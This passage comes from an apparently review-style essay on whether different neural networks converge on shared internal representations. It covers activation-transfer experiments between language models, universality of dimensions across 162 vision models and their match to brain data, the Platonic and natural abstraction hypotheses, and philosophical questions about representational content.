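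*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, from August 2026, reports mixed results. The study trained small neural networks to translate a question's representation from one model to another. For three pairs of ordinary language models, the translation picked out the right question from 20 candidates 45% to 50% of the time, versus 5% by chance. The study then inserted the translated state into the receiving model and checked whether the text that model wrote was closest to the right question.

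| Sender → receiver | Right question inserted | Wrong question inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |

Only the first pair showed an effect, with seven successes in 30 trials. The trials used each of ten questions three times, so they were not fully independent, and the corrected p-value of 0.047 probably overstates the evidence. Even in the successful trials, the output usually did not answer the question. For example, a question about the square of 9 led to text about the area of a triangle. The lack of an effect in the other two pairs is weak evidence against a shared representation, because the study inserted one state at a fixed middle layer and did not search for the best layer for each pair.

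The successful transfers between language models moved the representation of a single subject, such as a country or an author, while the failed ones involved whole questions or chains of reasoning. This may be because models share representations of things more than ways of combining them. But the failed experiments also used weaker models or less carefully made maps, and no study has varied the content while keeping the method the same.

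### Shared representations and reasoning

*Convergence Without Understanding* argues more directly that models with similar representations reason differently. It uses 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and common misconceptions. It mainly compares 14 models of up to 14 billion weights, with two models of about 70 billion weights as a check.

| Comparison | CKA |
|---|---|
| Hard problems (solved by at most 4 of 14 models) | 0.897 |
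| Easy problems (solved by at least 10) | 0.830 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after it | 0.274 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |

The paper does not correct these scores for chance agreement. It uses the plain CKA formula on centred activations, and its permutation tests check only whether differences are significant. Chance scores are higher for smaller sets, and there were 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones. For independent random vectors, that difference in set size could produce a gap of at most about 0.03, less than half of the observed 0.067.

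The mix of problems may matter more. Hard problems had higher CKA than easy ones in science (by 0.110) and common misconceptions (by 0.084), with almost no difference in common sense (0.007). In mathematics, easy problems scored higher by 0.122. The four gaps average only 0.02 in favor of hard problems, so much of the overall gap may come from hard and easy problems being drawn from different benchmarks. Chance could also have affected the separate results. If few of the science problems were hard and few of the mathematics problems were easy, small samples would push the scores in the directions observed. Mutual kNN, which is less affected by sample size, also found more agreement on hard problems (0.645 against 0.584). However, the paper gives the same figures for both k = 5 and k = 10, so one pair is probably an error.

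The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is large, but its meaning is unclear. The "decision" is the first layer at which a linear probe can predict, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly. All the activations come from the last token of the problem, before the model has written anything, so the comparison does not cover written reasoning. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.944 in middle layers and 0.917 in deep ones, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision.

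A third test examined whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly was right 66% of the time on another model, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe used changed 1.5% of answers on problems that all 14 models had solved, but there were only five such problems. On a larger set, it changed 5.5%. This is weak evidence that shared representations are unused, because a direction that predicts success may track how difficult a problem seems, and removing it may not affect how the model calculates the answer. *Plato's Key* tested information that the answer does depend on, and found that another model could often use it.

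The comparison with untrained models is also uncertain. The August study found CKA of 0.81 to 0.82 between untrained versions of two models and about 0.01 between the trained ones. But it used at most 48 words as inputs, and with so few, even unrelated wide representations get high CKA scores. Mutual kNN reversed the order, scoring trained models at 0.18 to 0.30 and untrained ones at 0.05 to 0.06. *Convergence Without Understanding* found untrained models more alike than trained ones even under mutual kNN, possibly because its longer prompts contained more surface features that untrained models represent similarly.

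### Identical outputs, different organisation

Two networks can also agree on every output but compute it differently. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so researchers can display the complete behaviour of every neuron as an image. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the variants they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the skull, starting from random weights and training it in the usual way.

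The two pictures were effectively identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network had no such symmetry until its output layer. Changing single weights in the bred network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, while similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture.

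A rotation might hide an orderly representation, as *Plato's Key* shows for language models. Kumar and colleagues therefore also changed many weights at once in random directions, which does not assume that neurons are the natural units. The bred network still produced meaningful variations, but the trained one did not.

The team examined only three pictures in detail, and the bred networks had grown gradually under human selection, unlike any large model. Huh and colleagues expect convergence when large networks learn many tasks, but each of these networks learned a single image. The experiment therefore doesn't test their hypothesis directly, but it does show that a network can match another's output on every input without reproducing its internal organisation.

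## Is there a shared core with a model-specific remainder?

Many of the comparisons so far found partial overlap. Pythia models trained with different seeds have some matching neurons but many more unmatched ones. Vision and language models agreed best when researchers kept only each model's three leading directions. One explanation is that every capable model learns a common core plus a model-specific remainder, and that the core is the part that matters.

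*Universality and Idiosyncrasy of Perceptual Representations*, a 2025 debate at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference (CCN), examined a strong version of this idea, the universal representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people share the representations that networks have in common but lack those specific to one network. Brian Cheung, a co-author of the Platonic paper, argued for the hypothesis along with Mick Bonner and Eghbal Hosseini. If they are right, there is little point in comparing networks to find the most brain-like one.

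If networks have a shared core and a model-specific remainder, some dimensions should recur in almost every model and the rest in almost none, with few in between. Removing the rare dimensions should have little effect on performance. The shared ones should stay the same whichever models are compared, and they should match data that wasn't used to select them, such as brain activity.

### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 models

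Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. They measured how widely the models share each dimension as follows:

1. For each model, convert the distances between photographs in the second-to-last layer into similarities between 0 and 1.
2. Approximate this table of similarities S by 50 dimensions, S ≈ WWᵀ. W has a row for each photograph and a column for each dimension, and none of its entries is negative. A column lists how strongly each photograph expresses that dimension.
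3. Pair the model's dimensions one-to-one with those of another model, and score each pair by the squared cosine between the two columns.
4. Correct these scores for chance by null calibration, with 1,000 shuffles of the other model's photographs.
5. Average a dimension's corrected scores over the other 161 models. The result is its universality.

The correction is needed because lists of non-negative numbers have a squared cosine above zero even when they are unrelated. For the dog, cat, wolf and jellyfish in the first section, "canine" is (1, 0, 1, 0) and "pet" is (1, 1, 0, 0). Half of the canines and half of the non-canines are pets, so the two properties are unrelated, but their squared cosine is 0.25.

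Universality ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54 across the 8,100 dimensions and averaged 0.196. Random noise scored 0.030. To find a ceiling for these scores, Mahner and colleagues factored each model's table five times from different random starts, and the median agreement between runs was 0.84. The most widely shared dimension reached 64% of that ceiling and the average one 23%. The team notes that the ceiling would probably be lower if they had also retrained each model, so both percentages may be too low.

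Online participants then looked at the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They judged whether the photographs shared a concept, a visual property, both or neither. The majority answer was "neither" for 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared. About 80% of the most shared dimensions involved a concept, such as food or animals.

The shared dimensions also mostly separate categories. In the most shared tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation was between kinds of object, while in the least shared tenth, about 71% was among photographs of the same kind. This is consistent with the earlier finding that networks trained from different seeds differ most within categories. Mahner and colleagues tried to measure sharing within each category, but the scores were no better than chance, probably because 12 photographs per category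 are too few.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that the dimensions behind people's similarity judgements are mostly conceptual, while visual properties play a larger part in those of networks. The newer results suggest that networks resemble each other most where they also resemble people.

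Some of the least shared dimensions may be artifacts of the factoring method. Agreement between repeated factorings of the same model fell as low as 0.23 for some dimensions, and a dimension that is poorly determined by one model's data is unlikely to recur in another model. Unstable autoencoder features raise the same problem. Dividing each dimension's universality by its stability, instead of comparing it with the median, would help separate unstable dimensions from model-specific ones.

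### Which models share the most?

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality. A model's average score had almost no correlation with its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04) or its number of weights (0.08). Architecture had no significant effect among 64 models trained on the same ImageNet task, and training on the larger ImageNet-21k made no difference in a comparison of 12 models.

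The evidence on the training objective is less clear. In a set of ResNet-50s trained on the same images for different tasks, the type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation in universality, and training on object or scene recognition produced the most shared dimensions. Two other comparisons of objectives found no significant effect, but they included only nine and ten models, and the estimated effects were large.

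The team also compared seven CLIP models that differed only in their training data. Their scores varied less than those of seven models picked at random. This suggests that the choice among these datasets matters little, but the CLIP models' shared architecture and objective may be why their scores were similar.

The result for accuracy also conflicts with *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which found that more accurate vision models were better at predicting each other's representations and activity in human visual cortex. The two teams tested different sets of models. They also used different methods, as Yu, Ma and colleagues used regression, which is more flexible than pairing individual dimensions. That difference may not explain the conflict, because universality correlated strongly (0.82)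 with a regression-based score when Mahner and colleagues computed both.

### Do the unshared dimensions matter?

Models with more widely shared dimensions were better at predicting brain activity and human judgements. Mahner and colleagues used each model's 50 dimensions to predict recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. Across models, average universality correlated at 0.74 with the accuracy of these predictions, and at 0.76 with accuracy in predicting about 4.6 million human judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out.

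The team then split each model's dimensions at their median universality. The more shared half predicted 42% of the human choices and the less shared half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The second half's advantage over guessing was therefore a little under half as large as the first's. The less shared half also predicted the monkey recordings less well. These results support the idea of a shared core that matters for predicting both kinds of data, although the less shared half of a model can include dimensions that are fairly widely shared.

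Another result is harder to reconcile with the idea of a shared core and a model-specific remainder. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much less of the model's similarity table the remaining dimensions explained. This loss was almost unrelated to the removed dimension's universality (the correlation was 0.01 across all dimensions, with a median of 0.08 within models). Model-specific dimensions contribute about as much to a model's geometry as shared ones. Two models could therefore have a common core and still have a low RSA or CKA score.

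The importance of the shared core therefore depends on the purpose. Shared dimensions are more useful for predicting brain responses and human behaviour, but they are no more important than other dimensions to how a model arranges photographs. Neither test shows which dimensions the model needs for its own task. The earlier experiment that switched off matched and unmatched neurons in a language model tested this more directly, and its results suggested that the matched neurons, the shared core, matter more.

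### Dimensions shared with the human brain

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, instead took all the principal components of many layers as dimensions. They used regression to predict each component from every other network in a set, and defined its universality as the median correlation between its predicted and actual values. To measure a component's similarity to the brain, they predicted it from brain scans of eight people who had seen the same 872 photographs. The last two columns of the table give the rank correlation between universality and similarity to the brain, before and after controlling for the component's rank by variance.

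| What differs between the networks | Networks | Components | Correlation | After controlling for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Initial weights, no training | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most components scored close to zero on both measures, while a small minority scored high on both. Almost no components were similar to the brain but found in only a few networks. A LessWrong post, *universal dimensions of visual representation*, called the study "among the strongest evidence yet" for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

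The correlations alone are weaker evidence of a meaningful core than they look. Minor components may be hard to predict from either another network or a brain, which would produce a correlation even without such a core. Controlling for rank lowered the correlations for trained networks by 38% to 53%, so this may be part of the explanation. The correlation was also highest for untrained networks, which can share only what the images and the architecture impose. The shared components of trained networks were much more similar to the brain than those of untrained ones, which is stronger evidence of a meaningful core. In the late layers, the shared components of trained networks grouped photographs by subject, while those of untrained networks mainly reflected coarse patterns of light and dark.

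Chen and Bonner also reduced each network to its ten or five most universal components. The RSA similarity between trained networks and visual cortex did not fall, and rose slightly on average. The core-and-remainder idea predicts this, but RSA depends mainly on high-variance directions, and the universal components tended to be among them. The test may therefore have missed anything the other components share with the brain.

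This link with variance contrasts with the finding that a dimension's universality was almost unrelated to its contribution to the similarity table. The results may differ because the representations were divided up in different ways. The first few principal components capture as much variance as possible, while the non-negative dimensions are not ordered by variance. How much of a model's geometry belongs to the shared core may therefore depend on how researchers define a dimension.

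Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, selected sentences and images on which models' representations agreed or disagreed. According to the summary in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026), models and human brains also diverged on the inputs where models disagreed most. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that high-performing networks resemble brains because both converge on the same representations. The result could also arise because some inputs are ambiguous or unusual and produce varied responses in any system. *Barycentric alignment* adds that the field lacks measures of agreement on single inputs that are stable and comparable across large groups of models.

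### A boundary or a gradient?

Sharing might instead be a matter of degree, with no natural boundary between core and remainder. The figures from the 162 models make it possible to check a simple version of the core. Suppose that every dimension either matches in all models at the ceiling of 0.84 or matches in none. To produce the observed average of 0.196, 23% of the dimensions would have to be in the core, and the standard deviation would be

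0.84 × √(0.23 × 0.77) ≈ 0.35.

The actual standard deviation was 0.112, and no dimension scored above 0.54. A sharp division would give a standard deviation of about 0.26 even if core dimensions matched at only 0.54, so the scores are much closer together than such a division would make them. Chen and Bonner likewise note that many of their components had intermediate scores for both universality and similarity to the brain.

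Brain data are also evidence against a small core. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that people's visual cortices share dimensions across nearly four orders of magnitude, from those with the most variance to those with very little. If brains have this much in common, networks could share more than five or ten dimensions with them, and standard comparisons may miss the others.

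An average can also hide whether a dimension is shared by all models or only some of them. A dimension with a universality of 0.54 might have a moderate match in every other model, or a match at the ceiling in 64% of them and none in the rest. The median that Chen and Bonner used has a similar limitation. If 8 of the 18 other architectures predicted a component perfectly and the remaining 10 could not predict it at all, its score would be zero, the same as for a component unique to one network.

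Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, expect such groups. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot. The paper argues that networks, like organisms, adapt to their constraints (data, architecture and objective), so networks with similar constraints develop similar representations. The unshared dimensions would then be useful specialisations rather than noise.

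If the remainder consists of specialisations, models with similar training should share them, whereas if it is noise, knowing how a model was trained should not help predict its unusual dimensions. The earlier evidence that vision models form families by objective and architecture favours specialisation for at least part of the remainder. But networks that differ only in their initial weights also have many unshared components, which different constraints cannot explain.

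### Is the core shared by construction?

If researchers define the core as whatever models share most, models share it by definition. In any collection of models, some features are shared more than others, even if the sharing is slight or trivial. Chen and Bonner give the example of networks trained to count the red pixels in an image. The red-pixel count would be universal among those networks but would have little to do with brains or other networks.

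This is a practical concern because untrained networks also share representations. Mahner and colleagues compared untrained networks with one another and found an average universality of 0.223, slightly higher than the 0.196 for trained models. Sharing alone is therefore no sign that models have learned anything about the world. Among untrained networks, universality was unrelated to how well a network predicted the monkey recordings (a correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.74 for trained ones). It was correlated with how well a network predicted human judgements (0.67), although untrained networks were right only 35% of the time. The monkey recordings therefore give better evidence than the human judgements that the trained core is more than a by-product of images and architecture.

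Brain recordings do not fully solve the problem, because people also chose the models and the images. Bosch and colleagues point out that vision models mostly learn from photographs taken by people, and often from categories that people named. The models might agree with one another and with primate brains because the models and brains all specialise in the same things. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models are biased towards tasks people find useful and that their photographs show everyday objects.

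They also tested nine models after further training to match human similarity judgements. Universality rose in eight of them, and the average rose from 0.203 to 0.258. This increase is expected if the core reflects something that brains and networks both discover, but also if the comparison models were already human-centred, since more human-like training would then bring a model closer to them.

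Testing models trained on very different data would help decide between these explanations. In a preliminary analysis, Chen and Bonner compared networks trained on separate collections of objects, scenes or faces. The networks still shared some dimensions, and these were again the most similar to the brain. Mahner and colleagues tested four networks of this kind against their 162 models. Universality was 0.056 for the network trained only on faces, 0.086 for the one trained on scenes, and 0.102 and 0.106 for the two trained on varied objects. All four scores were below average, and the collections differed in size as well as content. The face network may have scored low because its training was narrow, but also because the photographs used in the comparison showed objects and few of the other models specialised in faces.

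## How much divergence can a claim of convergence tolerate?

The network trained only on faces shared few dimensions with other vision models, but this counts against convergence only if someone predicted that such a network would share them. Anyone who claims that two models will converge needs to specify what the models will have in common and how closely they will match in that respect.

### Equal distances, equal order, equal neighbours

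Shi and colleagues call such a specification a criterion. A criterion specifies one relation among the inputs, such as the distances between them or each input's set of nearest neighbours. It also specifies a tolerance, the largest mismatch that still counts as agreement, and the procedure, including the number of inputs, the layers and any correction for chance. A pair of models either passes or fails. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair that passes the first also passes the second.

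If no divergence is tolerated, equal distances between inputs are the strongest of the main criteria. Two models that meet it must rank the distances in the same order, and two models that rank them in the same order must give every input the same neighbours. Three models that place four animals on a line show that neither implication holds in reverse.

| Model | Dog | Wolf | Salmon | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
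| P | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| R | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

P and Q pass the order test because they put all six distances in the same order, beginning with dog–wolf and salmon–trout. They fail the distance test because no rescaling makes the distances equal. The wolf is three times as far from the salmon as from the dog in P, but eight times as far in Q. P and R pass the neighbour test because each animal has the same k nearest neighbours in both, whatever the value of k. They fail the order test because the closest pair is the dog and wolf in P, but the salmon and trout in R.

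A tolerance above zero can upset this ranking of criteria, because a strong criterion applied leniently can be easier to pass than a weak one applied strictly. CKA, which depends on the distances, is 0.98 for P and Q and 0.96 for P and R. If a criterion on distances accepts any CKA of at least 0.95, both pairs pass, even though P and R fail the exact test of order.

### The Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses

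Shi and colleagues place the Platonic hypothesis at the top of this ranking because the idealised learners in Huh and colleagues' argument have the same distances between all their representations. The Aristotelian hypothesis is much weaker because it requires only that representations share neighbours, and the main evidence for both hypotheses comes from comparing neighbours.

Vision and language models shared at most 16% of their neighbours in the original experiment, far too few to pass even the exact test of neighbours. Both hypotheses are therefore plausible only as claims that the mismatch shrinks as models improve. Such a claim is compatible with almost any amount of present disagreement unless it specifies how far the mismatch should shrink. For example, the levelling-off among newer language models contradicts the claim that agreement rises with every gain in ability, but not the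 claim that it rises until the models have used all the information that images and captions share.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* defends a version of convergence that specifies where models should differ. It describes a model's representation of an input X as

f(X) = A · (Z(X) ∘ M(X)) + noise.

Z(X) lists which attributes the input has, such as being an animal or having fur, and is the same for every model. M(X) lists the weight that a model gives each attribute, and ∘ multiplies Z(X) and M(X) entry by entry. A contains the model's direction for each attribute. The weights and directions depend on the architecture and training, and the noise comes from limited data.

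Suppose every input has ten attributes of equal weight, and the differences in direction and the noise change a similarity by at most 0.1. Two inputs that share six attributes then have a similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, and two that share only two have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.3, so all models agree that the first pair is more alike. But two inputs that share five attributes have a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. This overlaps with the range for six, so models can disagree about which of those pairs is more alike. On this account, models should agree on clear differences and disagree on fine ones, which fits the finding that they share fewer neighbours in larger sets.

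The account also makes testable predictions. If noise comes from limited data, models should agree more about common words than rare ones, and they did. Subtracting each model's average vector and scaling the results to equal length should remove some of the differences due to architecture and training, and this consistently raised agreement.

### Natural latents and approximation error

The natural abstraction hypothesis requires learners to agree only on information that matters far from its source. It has no place in this ranking because it is not about distances. Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) gives the example of balls bouncing in a box. Chaos soon erases any knowledge of their exact positions and speeds, leaving only their number, total energy and the volume of the box. Two learners could disagree completely about the positions without contradicting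 the hypothesis.

Wentworth and Lorell write their two conditions for a natural variable as equations, for a hidden variable Λ and two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The first is mediation,

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ),

which means that once Λ is known, neither part gives any further information about the other. The second is redundancy,

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0,

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, so either part alone is enough to work out Λ. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

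Real variables usually meet these conditions only approximately. Suppose that one agent's variable Λ satisfies redundancy with an error of at most ε_red bits, and that another agent's variable Λ′ satisfies mediation with an error of at most ε_med bits. Wentworth and Lorell prove that

H(Λ | Λ′) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

The right-hand side is the theorem's tolerance. It limits how much of the first agent's variable can be missing from the second agent's.

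In their example, someone flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. The coin's bias is unknown, and every bias is equally likely. One agent records whether most flips in the first batch were heads, and the other records the bias. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, so ε_red is 0.058. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so ε_med is zero. Knowing the bias is therefore guaranteed to leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, which is roughly the uncertainty in a yes-or-no guess that is right 98% of the time. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the guarantee is conservative.

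Whether 0.12 bits is a small error depends on the variable. The majority contains one bit of information. A yes-or-no variable that is true only 1% of the time contains 0.08 bits, so with the same error the theorem would allow the second agent to know nothing about it. The bound also gets worse as the number of parts grows. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two parts of 500 rolls instead of 1,000 separate parts.

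An exact natural latent need not exist, but as Harwood points out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, an approximate one always does if the tolerance is loose enough. A constant, which contains no information, satisfies redundancy perfectly and has a mediation error of I(X₁; X₂), the information that the two parts share. A copy of X₁ satisfies mediation perfectly and has a redundancy error of H(X₁ | X₂). These two errors add up to H(X₁), so the smaller one is at most half of it. For two fair coins, however they are related, some variable therefore qualifies at a tolerance of half a bit. The claim that the world contains approximate natural latents is trivial unless the tolerance is much stricter.

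Requiring redundancy also excludes some useful variables. A fogged mirror and goose pimples both depend on the temperature, but neither reveals it exactly. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* concerns cases like this, where the second part adds almost nothing about the variable once the first is known. It argues that there must then be a coarser variable, such as whether it is cold enough for fog, that nearly meets the strict condition. The original 2025 proof contained an invalid step, and a new proof followed in August 2026. If two learners track temperature with different precision, the result suggests looking for agreement on the coarser variable.

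The translation theorem does not imply that learners will use natural latents. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* uses two batches of 1,000 rolls of the same die to illustrate two properties that might lead learners to use them. The die's bias is the smallest summary of the first batch that keeps everything relevant to the second. It is also the largest piece of information that can be calculated from either batch alone. Wentworth and Lorell expect, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that learners with limited capacity will favour the smallest summary, and that learners that cannot rely on any single input will favour information available from several.

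### Which differences would count against natural abstractions?

The hypothesis allows two learners to differ in details that do not matter at a distance, and to encode the same summary in different ways. One learner's representation can be stretched or rotated relative to the other's, or divided into different features, as long as each learner's summary can be calculated from the other's.

Jenner, Lang and Chan object that "can be calculated" is too loose a standard, because some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If one learner stores X and another stores X scrambled by such a function, the two are equivalent in information-theoretic terms, although no feasible computation could recover X from the scrambled version. Wentworth agreed that the theory needs to cover encoding. One solution is to limit the allowed translations, for example to rotations, as *Plato's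 Key* did.

They also object that the result depends on how one divides the world into parts. Suppose two particles are equally likely to be at 3 and 1, 1 and 3, −1 and −3, or −3 and −1. Either particle's position reveals which side of zero both are on, so the two positions share information. One can also describe the same system by the midpoint (2 or −2) and half the difference between the positions (1 or −1). These two numbers are independent, so they share no information for a natural latent to summarise. Wentworth replied that the physical world strongly favours dividing things by location. The critics were not fully convinced, because physicists often find the midpoint a reasonable description.

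A third objection is that "irrelevant at a distance" doesn't define which differences are allowed until someone chooses the distance, just as mutual kNN needs a choice of k. Several of Wentworth's earlier results describe what remains relevant infinitely far away, but the speed of a gear matters a few feet away and not in another galaxy.

Incompatible summaries would count against the hypothesis. Suppose one learner describes a gear by its speed times its temperature, and another by its speed squared times its temperature. Neither summary can be calculated from the other. A gear with speed 2 and temperature 2 and a gear with speed 1 and temperature 4 have the same value for the first learner (4) but different values for the second (8 and 4). A gear with speed 2 and temperature 1 has the same value as the speed-1 gear for the second learner (4) but not for the first (2 and 4). Jenner, Lang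 and Chan use similar mixtures to explain that the hypothesis requires a roughly discrete set of summaries, such as speed and temperature, rather than a continuous range of combinations.

### Could any result refute the hypothesis?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can explain away every disagreement between learners. In its main example, an agent sees a 6 by 6 grid of pixels and can turn each one black or white. An agent rewarded for making the top half black and the bottom half white will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", while one rewarded for a white border and a black centre will develop different concepts. An agent with unlimited memory may need neither set of concepts, since it can store the right action for each pixel. A defender could attribute these differences to the agents' goals and constraints,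 and other differences to their senses or surroundings. But if the hypothesis covers only learners that are alike in all these respects, the post argues, it comes close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis" about identical systems.

In reply, Wentworth accepts only one of these conditions, that the learners' environments be mostly the same. He expects sufficiently capable learners to converge even if their senses differ, since people cannot see infrared light or radio waves but came to use the concepts anyway. He also says that a failure to converge among learners with different goals and constraints would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis, provided that their situation rewards general abilities and that they acquire them.

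Under this proviso, much of the evidence from small networks doesn't count against the claim. The 100 BERT runs that split between using grammar and matching words had the same training data, but their task was narrow. The proviso also risks circularity. Wentworth adds that a fully general learner must be able to use nearly all natural abstractions, so a defender could dismiss any learner that lacks one as insufficiently general. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure a model's generality separately, for example by the range of tasks it can perform, before they examine its concepts.

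In 2021, Wentworth proposed a cleaner test, which was to simulate a world, calculate which information remains relevant at a distance, train different learners in that world and check whether they find the same summaries. Almost two years later, in 2023, Jenner, Lang and Chan noted that no major experiment of this kind had taken place.

### Fixing the tolerance in advance

Claims about similarity scores can avoid the charge of explaining everything away if researchers decide beforehand what will count as agreement. Models that differ only in seed can provide a ceiling, and shuffled pairs of inputs can provide a floor. The result is then

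(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A mediocre similarity score can look much better when it is compared with a ceiling, such as the score between two models that differ only in their random seed. The features of Pythia and Mamba matched far from perfectly, but almost as well as those of two Pythia models with different seeds. But using seeds as the ceiling ignores all the divergence that seeds cause. In the small image networks where copies with different seeds shared 44% of the variance in their last layer, models with different objectives could reach the ceiling and still differ in more than half of the variance.

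A seed ceiling is therefore useful for testing whether a new objective or architecture adds divergence, but less suitable for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that separate runs will find the same summaries. If two capable models with different seeds disagree about a supposedly natural summary, that disagreement is evidence against the hypothesis and should not be subtracted as a baseline.

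The result depends just as much on the choice of floor. With random noise as the floor and repeated factorings of one model as the ceiling, agreement among the 162 vision models was about 20% of what was possible. That figure becomes slightly negative when untrained networks are the floor. Random noise accounts only for agreement due to chance, while untrained networks also account for agreement that the images and architecture produce without learning.

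Shi and colleagues fixed their tolerances before running most of their training experiments. They called agreement reliable if they could be 95% confident that more than 90% of pairs of runs would pass, and unreliable if they could be 95% confident that fewer than 80% would. Meeting the first standard takes at least 29 separate pairs, or 58 training runs, even if every pair passes, so studies of five or ten runs cannot meet it.

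Several of the predictions failed, which shows that a claim with a fixed tolerance can be refuted. But the result can still depend on which tolerance is chosen. Almost all the distances for the image networks failed to match, but they would have passed with a slightly looser tolerance. Because the theory did not determine the tolerance, results at several tolerances would be more informative than a single pass-or-fail result.

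Their own general hypothesis is only partly testable. Its claim that the criteria two models pass describe what the models share is a way of describing results, so no experiment could contradict it. The testable part is their predictions about which criteria independently trained models will meet under a particular objective or training method.

### Does the same structure mean the same content?

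Even a tolerance of zero, which requires every distance to match, allows two models to represent different things. In the first section's animal example, models A and D had identical geometry, but one encoded whether an animal was a pet and the other whether it wore a collar. *The Concept of Representation in ML* relates this difficulty to a long philosophical debate about what gives a mental state its content.

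One simple answer is that a state represents whatever causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a state normally caused by dogs may also occur when someone sees a horse in poor light. If causes alone determined what the state represents, it would represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and the person would not be mistaken. This is called the disjunction problem. The light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina also cause the state, and causation alone does not explain why the state represents the dog rather than one of these.

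According to teleosemantic theories, content depends on function, which in the classical versions comes from evolution. A state represents dogs if it evolved to guide behaviour towards dogs, so it is in error when a horse triggers it. This requirement seems to exclude artificial networks, which did not evolve. It also raises a puzzle about Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of a person created by lightning. He would have the same internal states as the person but no history to give them content. The philosopher Nicholas Shea also allows functions to come from learning and feedback, so a trained network could have representations in this sense. On this view, content depends partly on how later parts of the system use a state.

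*The Concept of Representation in ML* therefore takes similarity scores as evidence that models develop similar useful structures, not that these structures represent reality. The paper also cites Gröger and colleagues as proving that accidental correlations between activations and properties of the world multiply as models grow. Their result is actually about similarity scores between two models, but the paper's philosophical argument does not depend on that result.

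More varied inputs can rule out some interpretations, as the dog without a collar did for models A and D, but only if researchers think to include them. Changing a model's internal state tests more directly what that state does. For example, the successful swaps in *Plato's Key* showed that the recipient's later layers used the donor's state for France as information about France, at least for recalling its capital.
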